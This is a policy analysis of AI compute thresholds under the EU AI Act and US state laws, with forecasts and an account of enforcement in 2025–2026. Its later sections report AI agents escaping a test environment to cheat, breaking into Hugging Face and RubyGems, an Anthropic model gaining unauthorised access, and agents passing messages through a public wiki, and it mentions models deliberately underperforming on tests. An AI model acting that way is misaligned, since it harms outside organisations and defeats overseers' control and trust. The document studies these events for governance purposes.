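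The general rule is to count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, in particular any that directly updates its parameters. The annex does not name reinforcement learning, but the rule covers it because this training updates the parameters. The answers a model generates during reinforcement learning should also count, since it could not learn without them.

| Counts towards the total | Does not count |
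|---|---|
| Pre-training and fine-tuning | Tests of the finished model, including red-teaming |
| Generating synthetic training data that is not public, including discarded samples | Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible |
| Training of existing models whose weights the provider merges or builds on | Training of a larger model from which the provider distils a smaller one |
| Any other compute that updates the parameters | Training of separate reward models that score answers |
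| | Research experiments that only teach the staff something |

If a provider generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, for example, it has to count the compute for all 100. Its estimate may be off by up to 30 percent, so a provider that reports 8 × 10^24 FLOP in good faith may have used slightly more than 10^25. The provider must make the estimate before the main run starts and keep tracking compute afterwards.

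The Commission also treats everything a provider does to its own model after pre-training starts as part of the same model's lifecycle. If a company trains a base model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and later adds 2 × 10^24 FLOP of reinforcement learning, the total passes the threshold. The company then has two weeks to notify the Commission, even if it gives the reasoning version a new name.

These rules settled most of the questions that critics had raised about how to count compute under the Act. They also closed the gap that would have opened if developers had moved most of their training compute from pre-training to reinforcement learning. Caputo had doubted that the Act's wording about cumulative compute could cover reasoning models, but the Commission has now interpreted it to cover their training.

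It did not extend the count to compute used to answer users. The Act's preamble refers to methods that improve a model "prior to deployment", so counting this compute would probably require a change in the law. A model at 9 × 10^24 FLOP therefore stays below the threshold even if its operator later lets it reason 100 times longer.

Distillation is the other large gap. A provider that trains a small model on private answers from a large one must count the compute used to generate those answers, but not the compute used to train the large model. DeepSeek's later training of R1 used about 800,000 examples with an average length of 5,355 tokens. Generating that much text with a model that has 37 billion active parameters takes about 3.2 × 10^20 FLOP, a ten-thousandth of the compute behind V3. The exclusion is practical, because a company often cannot know how much compute went into somebody else's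 model, but it leaves out most of the computation behind a distilled model's ability.

A company that modifies another developer's model becomes a provider with its own duties only if the change is significant. The Commission's indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the company cannot find out or estimate the original model's compute, it uses a third of the relevant threshold instead. For a systemic-risk model, that is 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, as much as DeepSeek used to train V3. If a company exceeds the limit for a systemic-risk model, its modified version also counts as a systemic-risk model, and the company must notify the Commission.

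The one-third rule exempts the many firms that make small adjustments to a model for their own products, but it is poorly suited to reasoning models. If an outside company had given V3 the reinforcement learning that produced R1-Zero, it would have needed to use more than 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP to meet the test. By the estimate above, the actual run used at most about 6 × 10^22, yet it raised a mathematics score from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. The Commission concedes that few modifications meet the test at present and expects more to do so as companies use more compute on them. Because the test is only indicative, the Commission could still treat a smaller change as significant if the model's capabilities or risks had clearly shifted.

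The guidelines left the threshold at 10^25 and gave no timetable for changing it. For a model like R1, the most direct remedy is designation, which the Commission has been able to use since 2 August 2025. Designation requires the Commission to make the case for each model, which the threshold was meant to avoid.

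## More models cross the thresholds while lawmakers revise the definitions, 2025 to 2026

The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines explained how to count training compute but left the threshold at 10^25 FLOP. When EU negotiators chose that number in December 2023, GPT-4 was almost the only model above it. Epoch AI has since identified 33 publicly disclosed models at or above the threshold, and 22 more that are probably below it but could be above. As the list grows, it includes more models that are no longer near the frontier, a problem known as over-inclusion. Lawmakers can respond by raising the threshold, by testing capability directly, or by regulating companies instead of models. In 2025 and 2026, the EU debated the first two options, while US states moved partly towards the third.

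### How many models are above 10^25 FLOP

Epoch AI found its candidates by reviewing recent releases from developers with enough chips for very large training runs, such as Google, OpenAI and ByteDance. It also searched test leaderboards for models at least as good as the weakest one known to have crossed the threshold. It has high-precision compute figures for only nine of the 33 models and low-precision figures for 14, and it labels the other ten speculative. It gives no figure for eight of those ten, including o1, o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, but infers from their performance and the developers' hardware that training each one probably took more than 10^25 FLOP.

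Epoch AI estimates a model's undisclosed training compute from its test scores. For each available test, it fits an S-shaped curve relating scores to training compute, using models whose compute it knows, and finds the compute that matches the undisclosed model's score. It then takes the median of these estimates. To check the method, Epoch AI removed each known model in turn and estimated its compute as if it were undisclosed. The average error was a factor of 2.2, with a 90 percent interval from 1.1 to 5.

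In the check, the method based on test scores estimated that Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B was trained with 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, but the true figure was 7.9 × 10^24. An official relying on that estimate would have wrongly placed the model above the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus is on the list because its scores gave an estimate of 1.6 × 10^25. If that estimate is too high by as much, the model belongs below the threshold.

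In late November 2026, Epoch AI's list still ended with models from mid-2025, so 33 is a minimum. Nobody has published a reliable current total. At least one later model, xAI's Grok 4, belongs on the list. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, making it the largest training run Epoch AI knows of.

Counting the models that cross the thresholds has become harder because leading developers disclose less. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer publish parameter counts, dataset sizes or training times for several of their most resource-intensive models. Epoch AI doesn't use test scores to estimate the compute of reasoning models, since those scores depend partly on compute spent while answering. This rules out the method for most frontier models released after 2024. A figure marked "speculative" in Epoch AI's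 main database may be wrong by a factor of 30 in either direction, so a model listed at 10^26 FLOP could be below the EU threshold.

The list of known training runs may be missing some of the largest. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Grok-3 used an estimated 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP in February 2025. At that rate of growth, the largest run would have reached about 6 × 10^27 FLOP by September 2026, but the largest known run was still Grok 4, which used barely more compute than Grok-3. Either growth slowed sharply or developers kept larger runs secret, and there is some evidence for both.

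A company's own figures also depend on its method. *Thomson* (2026), a technical report on two language models, applies the Commission's hardware formula and gets 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP for the larger one. That total uses the chip utilisation measured at each stage of training. Assuming 30 percent throughout would have given less than half as much. The choice made no legal difference because both totals are less than a twentieth of the threshold, but it could easily change the legal status of a model near 10^25 FLOP.

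Epoch AI's list probably includes more models than would count separately under the AI Act. For example, it includes both GPT-4o and o1, and Epoch AI thinks OpenAI probably built o1 on a model at least as capable as GPT-4o. If OpenAI used GPT-4o itself, the Commission's guidelines would treat the two as one model. The list also includes Llama 4 Behemoth, which Meta was still training when Epoch AI added it.

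### Two forecasts from spring 2025

In April 2025, Kumar and Manning forecast that 103 to 306 models would exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and that 45 to 148 would exceed 10^26. They projected how much compute the industry would use for training and divided it among models of different sizes. For the end of 2026, they forecast 51 to 119 models above 10^25 (median 77) and 12 to 38 above 10^26 (median 24).

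Epoch AI published its own forecast a month later. It projected the size of each year's largest training run from investment in hardware, the computing power that money buys, and the length of the run. In the median scenario, the largest run grows by a factor of 4.6 each year. Epoch AI also expected the number of notable models to rise by 18 percent a year, and it distributed their training compute below the largest run in the pattern seen since 2010. It then sampled from this distribution to estimate how many models would exceed any chosen threshold.

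The central projection was about 30 models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, 80 by 2028 and 235 by 2030. In the conservative scenario, investment levels off after the clusters already under construction are finished, and only three models a year come within a factor of ten of the largest training run. The total above 10^26 FLOP is then 10 models by the start of 2027 and 61 by 2030. In the aggressive scenario, the largest cluster costs about $1 trillion by 2030 and more than 50 models a year come within a factor of ten of the largest run. That raises the total to 80 models by the start of 2027 and 528 by 2030.

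The two studies' central forecasts for the end of 2026, 24 and 30, are close, but they cover different sets of models. Epoch AI counts only notable models, those that set a record, attract many citations or users, cost a lot to train, or have historical importance. It also requires a new training run, so DeepSeek-V3 and R1 count as one model. Kumar and Manning forecast foundation models generally. The difference is small near the frontier, where nearly every model is notable, but it grows as the frontier moves further above a fixed threshold. Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models above 10^23 FLOP, of which 156 were notable.

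Public data are too thin to score either forecast properly. The number of models above the 10^25 threshold probably reached at least 51, the lower end of Kumar and Manning's range. About 30 models crossed that threshold in the 18 months to mid-2025, and only 18 more needed to cross it in the next 18 months to reach 51. Reaching their median forecast of 77 would have required 44 crossings in the same period.

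The forecasts for 10^26 look more doubtful. Epoch AI's published estimates put only Grok-3, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4 above that threshold, and the Claude estimate is speculative, with a likely range that starts at half the threshold. Sexton (2026) wrote in *What Are Frontier AI Models?*, a May memo for the US think tank Third Way, that only a handful of models were believed to have passed it. That is below Kumar and Manning's range and below even Epoch AI's conservative scenario. Because developers disclose so little, the true number could be several times higher. But Epoch AI's median scenario assumed steady growth in the number of notable models, and that assumption failed in the first year. Stanford HAI counted 95 in 2025, slightly fewer than in 2024, though some of the shortfall may disappear as researchers add models they missed.

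Forecasts for the 10^25 threshold have been even less certain. *Training Compute Thresholds – Key Considerations for the EU AI Act*, by Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), gives projections for three dates up to August 2026, with intervals that together span 25 to 2,007 models. The AI Office's staffing needs would differ greatly across that range.

### Raising the EU threshold

France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on local firms. Bertuzzi (2025) reported their position in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, an article for the news service MLex, three days before the rules for general-purpose models began to apply. Experts including Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the International AI Safety Report, also supported revising the threshold and giving companies a way to rebut the classification. The Act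 already allows rebuttals, so the experts presumably wanted an easier or clearer procedure.

France stood to gain from a threshold of 10^26 FLOP. The French company Mistral is the only EU developer on Epoch AI's list, and the higher threshold would exempt both of its listed models, which are at 1.1 × 10^25 and 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. It would also exempt most competing models, because only two of the 25 models with a compute figure are above 10^26. No German developer is on the list, so Germany's case depended more on companies that might cross the threshold later.

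Erben and colleagues recommended the same tenfold increase for a different reason. Their study is part of a collection by outside experts for the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service, and does not represent the Commission's position. They wanted the threshold to cover only the 10 to 20 most advanced models, few enough for the AI Office to examine thoroughly. They thought that a threshold of 10^25 would have the office spend its time on older models that probably pose no systemic risk.

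A threshold of 10^26 would arguably have been consistent with the original choice. When negotiators agreed on 10^25, the largest known model was Gemini 1.0 Ultra, at five times the threshold. In the summer of 2025, the largest was Grok 4, at five times 10^26. A tenfold increase would therefore have restored the original ratio between the largest known run and the threshold, but only temporarily. If the largest runs grow four to five times a year, as Erben and colleagues assume, they grow tenfold in 17 to 20 months.

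The argument for lowering the threshold is based on capability. Developers need less compute each year to reach a given level of ability, so a fixed threshold already lets more capable models through. Raising it tenfold would let through models that are more capable still. DeepSeek's R1, which was a third of the way to 10^25, would have been 3 percent of the way to 10^26. Erben and colleagues accept that efficiency gains are a reason to lower the threshold. But they also consider the office's limited staff and society's ability to adapt, since a capability can become less dangerous once people have built defences against it. They would lower the threshold only as a last resort, because doing so would bring in many older models. They would rely on other powers to deal with capable models below it.

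It therefore matters how well those other powers work, chiefly the Commission's power to designate a model below the threshold. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) proposes using it for ESM3, a protein model trained with 10^24 FLOP. The Act's criteria for designation include a model's input and output types, and give biological sequences as an example. The Commission would still have to accept that a protein model is general-purpose, which is not obvious. Each designation needs an argument of this kind, so a higher threshold would save work on old models but add work on efficient new ones.

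There are also ways to get around any training threshold. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists four that earlier researchers had identified:

- fine-tuning a smaller model that already exists
- reusing components of other models
- expanding an existing model
- spending unusually large amounts of compute when the model answers

The Commission's counting rules deal with part of the first three, but no threshold based on training compute can deal with the fourth.

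### Reviews, moving thresholds and tests of capability

A single increase would soon be out of date, so Erben and colleagues also considered how the EU could keep adjusting the threshold. One option, which Heim and Koessler had considered earlier, is to keep it at a tenth of the compute used in the largest known training run. With Grok 4's run as the largest, the threshold would be about 5 × 10^25 FLOP, half of what Erben and colleagues recommend. Besides Grok 4, four of the 25 models with a compute figure on Epoch AI's list would be clearly above it.

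A threshold that moves with the largest training run would keep the number of covered models fairly stable. Kumar and Manning's median forecast was that 14 to 16 models a year would come within a factor of ten of the largest run between 2025 and 2028, whereas the number crossing a fixed threshold would rise every year. But a moving threshold depends on knowing the size of the largest run. If developers keep their biggest runs secret, a threshold based on public information stops moving. A developer could also disclose a very large run early to raise the threshold and exempt its rivals, or itself, from the rules.

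Another option is to hold reviews at fixed intervals, and Erben and colleagues suggest two a year. At current growth rates, the largest training run roughly doubles in size in six months, so each review would have to set the threshold with that doubling in mind. Fixed dates make planning easier, but companies might time their training runs around them. A third option is continuous monitoring by a permanent expert body, which could react quickly to a breakthrough but would leave companies less sure of the rules. Erben and colleagues lean towards continuous monitoring combined with the regular reviews. To limit the uncertainty for companies, they suggest that officials publish the range in which they expect the threshold to move.

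The Act requires none of these schedules and, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes, has no formula for automatic updates. That flexibility is useful when nobody agrees on the direction of change, but it also lets officials postpone a decision indefinitely.

In another study in the collection, Hobbhahn, Hovy and colleagues (2025) propose testing capability directly. They combine scores from standard tests of general knowledge, science, mathematics and coding into a simple measure of general capability. The weights come from principal components analysis, a statistical method that finds the weighted combination of scores that best captures the differences between models. The authority would choose a reference model, and any model that scored at least about as well would count as having high-impact capabilities. The tests and weights would be updated every six months.

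This comes closer to the Act's own definition, which depends on matching the most advanced models. It would also correct the main errors of a compute threshold. An old model such as Inflection-2 would no longer qualify once a more advanced model became the reference, and an efficient model such as R1 could qualify despite its low training compute.

But capability tests have the two drawbacks that Heim and Koessler cited when they argued for compute. A developer could make its model do badly on the test on purpose, a problem Hobbhahn and colleagues address with additional safeguards, and the test gives no warning before training. By contrast, Erben and colleagues think a developer usually knows one to three weeks before the main training run that its model will cross a compute threshold, which gives the AI Office months to prepare. The two studies are therefore largely complementary, since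 compute can be used to identify models early and tests can be used later to decide which of them still belong in the class.

The Commission can check compute figures better than outsiders can, but it relies mostly on information from the companies. Erben and colleagues recommend that each provider report two estimates, one based on its hardware and one based on the size of the model and its data. The two methods rarely differ by more than a factor of two, so a larger gap would be a reason to investigate. Unusually good performance for a model's reported compute would be another. Erben and colleagues also recommend protected channels for whistleblowers. Unreported training runs are harder to detect, because finding them might require data from cloud providers that the AI Office may have no legal power to obtain.

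### The threshold stays at 10^25

Bertuzzi reported that the Commission would brief member states on 18 September 2025 about its plan to update the threshold. The Commission preferred to update the threshold separately from the EU's broader effort to simplify its digital rules, since it could do so by delegated act without reopening the whole law.

Almost seven months after that date, it still had not committed to a change. On 9 April 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that tens of models were expected to pass 10^25 in the coming months, and described the issue as an early test of whether the Act could keep up with the market. *Beyond Training* listed the threshold as in force in September 2026, after the AI Office's enforcement powers had begun. The Commission's website describes the threshold as under review, so the lag is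 at least 33 months from the date negotiators chose the number.

The delay was partly justified. Developers plan large training runs months ahead, and a change during a run would alter their duties after they had committed the money. Raising the threshold would also have released companies from the rules just as officials gained the power to enforce them. But those are reasons to announce a change early, and the Commission had known since at least July 2025 that experts and governments wanted one. By leaving the threshold unchanged, the Commission increased the office's workload with every new model.

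### Three state laws with a threshold of 10^26

California, New York and Illinois passed laws on frontier models while the EU was debating its threshold. Governor Newsom signed California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047 and 930 days after GPT-4's release. The law took effect on 1 January 2026 (Center Forward, 2026), 1,024 days after GPT-4's release.

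New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, a year after California's law. Illinois followed with SB 315 in mid-2026, more than three years after GPT-4's release. KPMG (2026) describes the Illinois law as based on the other two. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) summarises all three as laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

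SB 53 applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, including compute from later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Sexton notes that the RAISE Act uses the same number. SB 1047 and the 2023 executive order also used it, but SB 53 was the first of the three to cover a known model, Grok-3, from the start. If training efficiency triples each year, as is commonly assumed, a model trained with 10^26 FLOP in January 2026 would match one trained with about 11 times as much compute when Biden signed the order.

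California added a test of company size, which Master of Something's *The AI Regulation Map* lists as $500 million in annual revenue, including affiliated companies. All developers above the compute threshold have some duties, but only those that also meet the revenue test must publish a framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. New York agreed to a similar revenue test when it amended the RAISE Act to bring it closer to California's law.

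Unlike SB 1047's cost test, the revenue test won't exempt larger and larger training runs as chips get cheaper. But a well-funded start-up could train one of the world's most capable models before its revenue reaches $500 million, and so avoid the heavier duties.

The three laws also require less than SB 1047 would have. Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes a shift in state bills after the veto towards transparency and away from liability. Brookings likewise sees California as choosing disclosure over controls on what models can do. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* treats published safety frameworks as the centre of an emerging consensus that includes bills in Michigan and Massachusetts. Covering too many models is therefore less of a burden in these states than in the EU, because a company that has already published a safety framework can usually extend it to another model, while a full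 evaluation has to start again for each one.

Under-inclusion is the bigger problem for the states. The European Commission can designate a dangerous model even if it falls below the threshold, but Sexton points out that the California and New York laws have no explicit equivalent. A model like R1 falls outside those laws however capable it is. According to the Carnegie Endowment, critics of SB 1047 had warned about this kind of gap.

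California's SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the law's main definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. Changing a threshold would still take another act of the legislature, whereas SB 1047 would have let an agency change the compute figure itself. The Commission can change its threshold itself but has no deadline for doing so.

The companies also do not know whether the state laws will last. KPMG warns that the federal government may challenge or override some of them, but suggests that similar laws in several states could become a national standard in practice. Sexton would prefer Congress to set one standard, with authority to designate models by capability.

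### Regulating companies instead of models

Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argued for a more fundamental change in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment. They proposed choosing which companies to regulate by characteristics of the company, such as its spending on AI research and development, rather than by the compute used to train a particular model. The duties would then apply to the company's operations as a whole.

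The case for regulating companies rather than individual models rests partly on the weakness of compute as a measure of capability, which reasoning models had made worse. It also rests on the harm a company can cause through a model it uses only internally, through poor security around its research, or by ignoring what its own staff have found. None of these depends on whether one training run exceeded 10^25 FLOP. A rule for companies also avoids much of the argument about when a modified model becomes a new one. Bank supervisors similarly examine how a bank manages its risks as well as its individual loans.

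Epoch AI's list gives this argument some support. Its 33 models come from only 12 developers, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic account for 19 of them. An authority that supervised companies would oversee 12 developers instead of 33 models, and its list would not grow whenever one of them released another model. Supervising companies could also work better for products built around models. Sexton notes that agentic systems such as OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Cowork are not themselves frontier models and may fall outside rules for models, although the same companies build them.

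DeepSeek's final training run for V3 was cheap, although research and staff cost much more. A spending or revenue test high enough to spare ordinary start-ups might therefore also spare the next company like it. Compute thresholds missed R1 as well, so this is no reason to prefer them, but regulating companies would not solve the problem of rivals that catch up with fewer resources. A revenue test can also catch a large company that trains a modest model for its own products, unless the law includes a further test of what the company has built.

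SB 53 handles this last problem by combining the two approaches. A company's revenue matters only if it has trained a model above 10^26 FLOP, so a large retailer with a small model is exempt. The law keeps the weaknesses of the compute threshold, however, because a rich company that stays below 10^26 is also exempt. Adding a research spending test as an alternative to the compute threshold would close that gap for large companies and leave only small, efficient developers exempt.

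The choice also depends on the duty. The duties to protect model weights, support whistleblowers and report incidents apply across all of a company's work, so it makes sense to assign them by company. Evaluating whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon has to be done model by model, and an authority still needs a way to choose which models to evaluate. A regularly updated compute threshold remains useful for that choice, even in a system that mainly supervises companies.

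## The rules apply and enforcement begins, August 2025 to December 2026

The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models began to apply to developers on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. During that year, AI agents started breaking into other organisations' computers. Developers of older models have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

### Which models the dates caught

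When the duties began, the leading models included OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and xAI's Grok 4. All four were already on the market, so their developers got two more years, until August 2027, to comply for those models. OpenAI released GPT-5 five days later and had to comply for it immediately, even though it was trained with about a fifth as much compute as Grok 4, which had the largest known training run.

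The grace period has a practical justification, since a developer cannot easily reconstruct how it collected the data for a model it finished before the rules applied. The delay also matters less if users soon move to newer models, and by August 2027 each of these four will be at least two years old. Models with published weights are the exception, because people can keep running and modifying them for years.

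A year later, the leading models had changed. In late July 2026, OpenAI's flagship was GPT-5.6 Sol, and Anthropic's most capable models were Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. It is less clear which of them Europeans could use. The US government had blocked both Anthropic models in June, and in September the Commission declined to say which model versions were available in the EU (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

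The year without penalties gave both sides time to prepare. Mätzler, whose firm represents model developers in the EU, describes supervision in that period as very cooperative. Developers could check whether the rules covered their models, write the required documentation, appoint an EU representative and sign the Code of Practice, a voluntary code that offers one way to comply. The drawback was that when serious incidents occurred, the Commission could not yet fine a developer for neglecting any duties it had. Agents from OpenAI attacked RubyGems, a public library of software packages, in May 2026, and OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face in July.

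According to the law firm Steptoe, the regulation that postponed the Act's high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028 entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before many of those duties would have begun. The regulation did not change the duties for general-purpose models, so the lags for frontier models stayed the same. A dataset should still record both the application date legislators originally enacted and the date the duty actually started, because the difference between them is a separate delay.

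### What the AI Office could do, and with how many people

Cornelißen lists the Commission's powers over model developers under the Act: requests for information, evaluations, corrective orders up to a recall, and fines. The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can fine a company for giving an incomplete or misleading answer to a request, as well as for breaking the underlying rules.

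The Commission needs information to decide whether to evaluate a model, and it needs the evaluation to defend an order in court. Before issuing an order, it normally holds a structured dialogue in which the company can offer commitments, which the Commission can then make binding. Even a determined regulator would therefore probably take months to get from its first request for information to an order.

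Staffing is another limit. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported that the unit responsible for evaluations had 36 staff just before the powers began. That is about one person for each of the 33 models on Epoch AI's list, which ends in mid-2025. If the threshold covered only the 10 to 20 most advanced models, as Erben and colleagues had recommended, the unit would have two to four people per model.

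The unit has some help. Mätzler notes that the AI Office appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing and opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build on other developers' models. By 10 September, the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was testing Claude Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. But in an open letter, several campaign groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell argued that the most demanding duties still depend on what companies declare about themselves. Uuk reports that they want the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations, including the figures for training compute.

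### The first requests for information

Mätzler dates the AI Office's first formal requests to 24 August 2026. This is more reliable than the date of 1 September given in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026), because Mätzler's firm works for the kind of companies that received the requests, and a Commission spokesman had confirmed them before September.

Each request was titled "Simple request for information", though Mätzler found them more complicated than the title suggests. Developers of systemic-risk models received additional questions about their duties to evaluate models, reduce risks and report incidents. According to a Commission spokesman, quoted by Cornelißen from Agence Europe, one strand of the requests covered safety and security and another covered copyright and transparency.

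The same report says the requests went mainly to companies that were not yet in informal contact with the AI Office. OpenAI and Anthropic were in close contact with it, and by mid-September the Commission had not said whether either had received a formal request. This weakens the measure that makes the EU look fastest, which counts the August requests as a response to what OpenAI's models had done in July.

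### From the July incident to the autumn's questions

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of two of its models when they escaped the test environment. They used a previously unknown flaw in another company's software to reach the internet and then broke into Hugging Face's live systems. Stan reports that they did this to cheat on the test. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI models escaped testing environment* (2026) bases its account of the testing on OpenAI's own statement.

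Hugging Face reported the breach about a week before anyone outside OpenAI knew that OpenAI's models were responsible. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation* (2026) dates OpenAI's disclosure to 21 July. That is the best trigger date for measuring governments' responses, because from then on officials knew that an AI developer's models had caused the breach.

| Date in 2026 | Step | Days after disclosure |
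|---|---|---|
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses that its models caused the breach | 0 |
| 2 August | EU enforcement powers begin, as planned since 2024 | 12 |
| 22 August | News that OpenAI wants California to strengthen SB 53 | 32 |
| 24 August | AI Office sends its first requests to more than 30 companies | 34 |
| 11 September | Commission says it could recall models | 52 |
| 18 September | California's governor orders recommendations | 59 |
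| 24 September | Two US senators introduce a bill for a federal AI safety board | 65 |
| 14 October | News of EU requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents | 85 |
| 18 November | California publishes its recommendations | 120 |
| 24 November | News of further EU questions to both companies | 126 |
| Open | EU order or fine | At least 126 |
| Open | New California statute on such incidents | At least 134 |

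The Commission's strongest public reaction came on 11 September, when a journalist asked about OpenAI's agents. Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said the Act was "not just a set of rules on paper anymore" and that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases. Cornelißen considers it new for the Commission to mention a recall in connection with particular incidents. Regnier's reply was only a statement, so it does not count as a substantive response under Liu's test.

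The questions about the incidents do count. On 14 October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises the Euronews article, says the AI Office sent requests to the two companies after it found that the documents they had volunteered were insufficient. One request concerned the Hugging Face breach, and the other concerned a recent Anthropic model that had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, had confirmed the requests at a summit in Dublin.

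The Commission has not published the date of these requests. The lag from OpenAI's disclosure was 34 days if they belonged to the August round, and up to 85 days if the AI Office sent them just before the news appeared. Both figures are short compared with the years between GPT-4 and the AI Act's enforcement, but the AI Office could act that quickly only because its powers happened to begin 12 days after the disclosure. If the same incident had happened in July 2025, the office would have had to wait at least a year before it could make a request backed by a fine.

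By 24 November the Commission had asked both companies for more information. According to Uuk's summary of a report, it wanted to know how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment and security. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. The Commission had not announced an order or a fine, so the lag to either cannot yet be measured. Four months is not long for such a case, given the steps that come before an order, but the question of how many incidents had occurred was still unanswered.

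Part of the reason is that the public, and perhaps regulators, learn about incidents late. Researchers did not publicly report the May attack on RubyGems until 11 September, at least 103 days after it happened. Counting from that attack instead of the July disclosure would add at least 51 days to every figure in the table. On 5 September, OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used a wiki in the Austrian city of Graz to pass messages to one another. Two days later, the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed an incident report about it but would not say when the report had arrived. The Act requires developers of systemic-risk models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". Cornelißen cites reporting that OpenAI's leadership had known for weeks. Without the filing date, outsiders cannot calculate how long the company took to tell the regulator, or how long the regulator then took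 to act.

### Whether the AI Act covers a model that escapes during testing

*AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers dispute whether the Act applies to these incidents. The Act covers models from the day they reach the market, and PYMNTS describes the models that broke into Hugging Face as unreleased, so a company could argue that its duties under the Act had not yet begun.

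Stan identifies one of the two models as Sol, OpenAI's flagship, which helps the Commission. If OpenAI had already put a version of Sol on the European market, the Commission could treat the tested version as the same model, because under its guidelines everything a developer does after pre-training starts is part of one lifecycle. The duties to assess and reduce risks would then cover the risks of testing. The second model is a harder case if no European customer could use it yet. The guidelines are also not binding.

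The July amendment may help with later cases. Caputo had pointed out that the Act regulated models, although agents built on them were becoming a major source of risk. According to Steptoe, the amendment makes the AI Office the sole supervisor, with some exceptions, of AI systems whose developer also made the underlying model. The office can inspect those systems, order corrections and fine their developers. This puts most of the big developers' own agents under the same supervisor as their models, but it doesn't resolve the dispute about systems that have not reached the market.

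### Why SB 53 did not cover the breach

California's SB 53 took effect well before the incident and had been in force for 201 days when OpenAI disclosed it. But when the breach became public, the state said it did not meet the law's reporting threshold, according to Pho (2026) in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*.

SB 53 requires developers to report a "critical safety incident". According to a California Assembly analysis, losing control of a frontier model qualifies only if it causes death or bodily injury. Harm from a "catastrophic risk" also qualifies, but California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) limits that term to risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls qualifies only if this shows a materially higher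 catastrophic risk. The breach at Hugging Face injured nobody and, as far as is known, caused far less than $1 billion of damage.

The legislators had foreseen this kind of event. Their definition of catastrophic risk includes cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, and models that evade their developer's control, but it requires far more harm than occurred. A regulator would want to study a breach that hurts nobody before a worse one happens. The high threshold spares companies from reporting every minor failure in a test, which was a reasonable aim when such failures stayed inside the laboratory. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, told Pho that Governor Newsom should have chosen the original bill.

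The lag calculated from SB 53's effective date is therefore −201 days for an incident the law did not cover. Liu's idea of a capability mismatch describes this case better than any number of days. For incidents, it seems right to restart the count at disclosure and end it when a rule covers that kind of event. By that measure, California's lag has not ended.

### What California asked for and what it received

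OpenAI was among the first to ask for a change. Chen (2026), in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, reported on 22 August that the company wanted SB 53's framework to "be amended to expand safeguards". Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, points out that OpenAI had opposed the law. Its change of position removed one political obstacle, but proposing amendments also gave the company an early chance to shape them.

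Newsom acted on 18 September, 59 days after the disclosure. The preamble to the Governor of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) mentions AI agents that had hacked other companies, in some cases undetected for months, so the order was clearly a response to the incidents. It gave the state's Government Operations Agency until 16 November to assess four possible changes to state law. The governor published the resulting report on 18 November, two days after the deadline. The table compares the order with the recommendations in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

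| The order asked about | The report recommended |
|---|---|
| Independent verifiers working inside large developers' laboratories | Mandatory independent testing and verification throughout training, development and deployment |
| Independent checks of the safety documents that companies must file | Covered by the same requirement |
| A verified "kill switch" for frontier models | Verified plans for containing and shutting down models, and state power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency |
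| A definition of critical safety incidents that includes loss of control | Wider reporting of safety incidents |
| Not in the order | Minimum standards set by the state for all AI companies |
| Not in the order | State power to cap recursive self-improvement |

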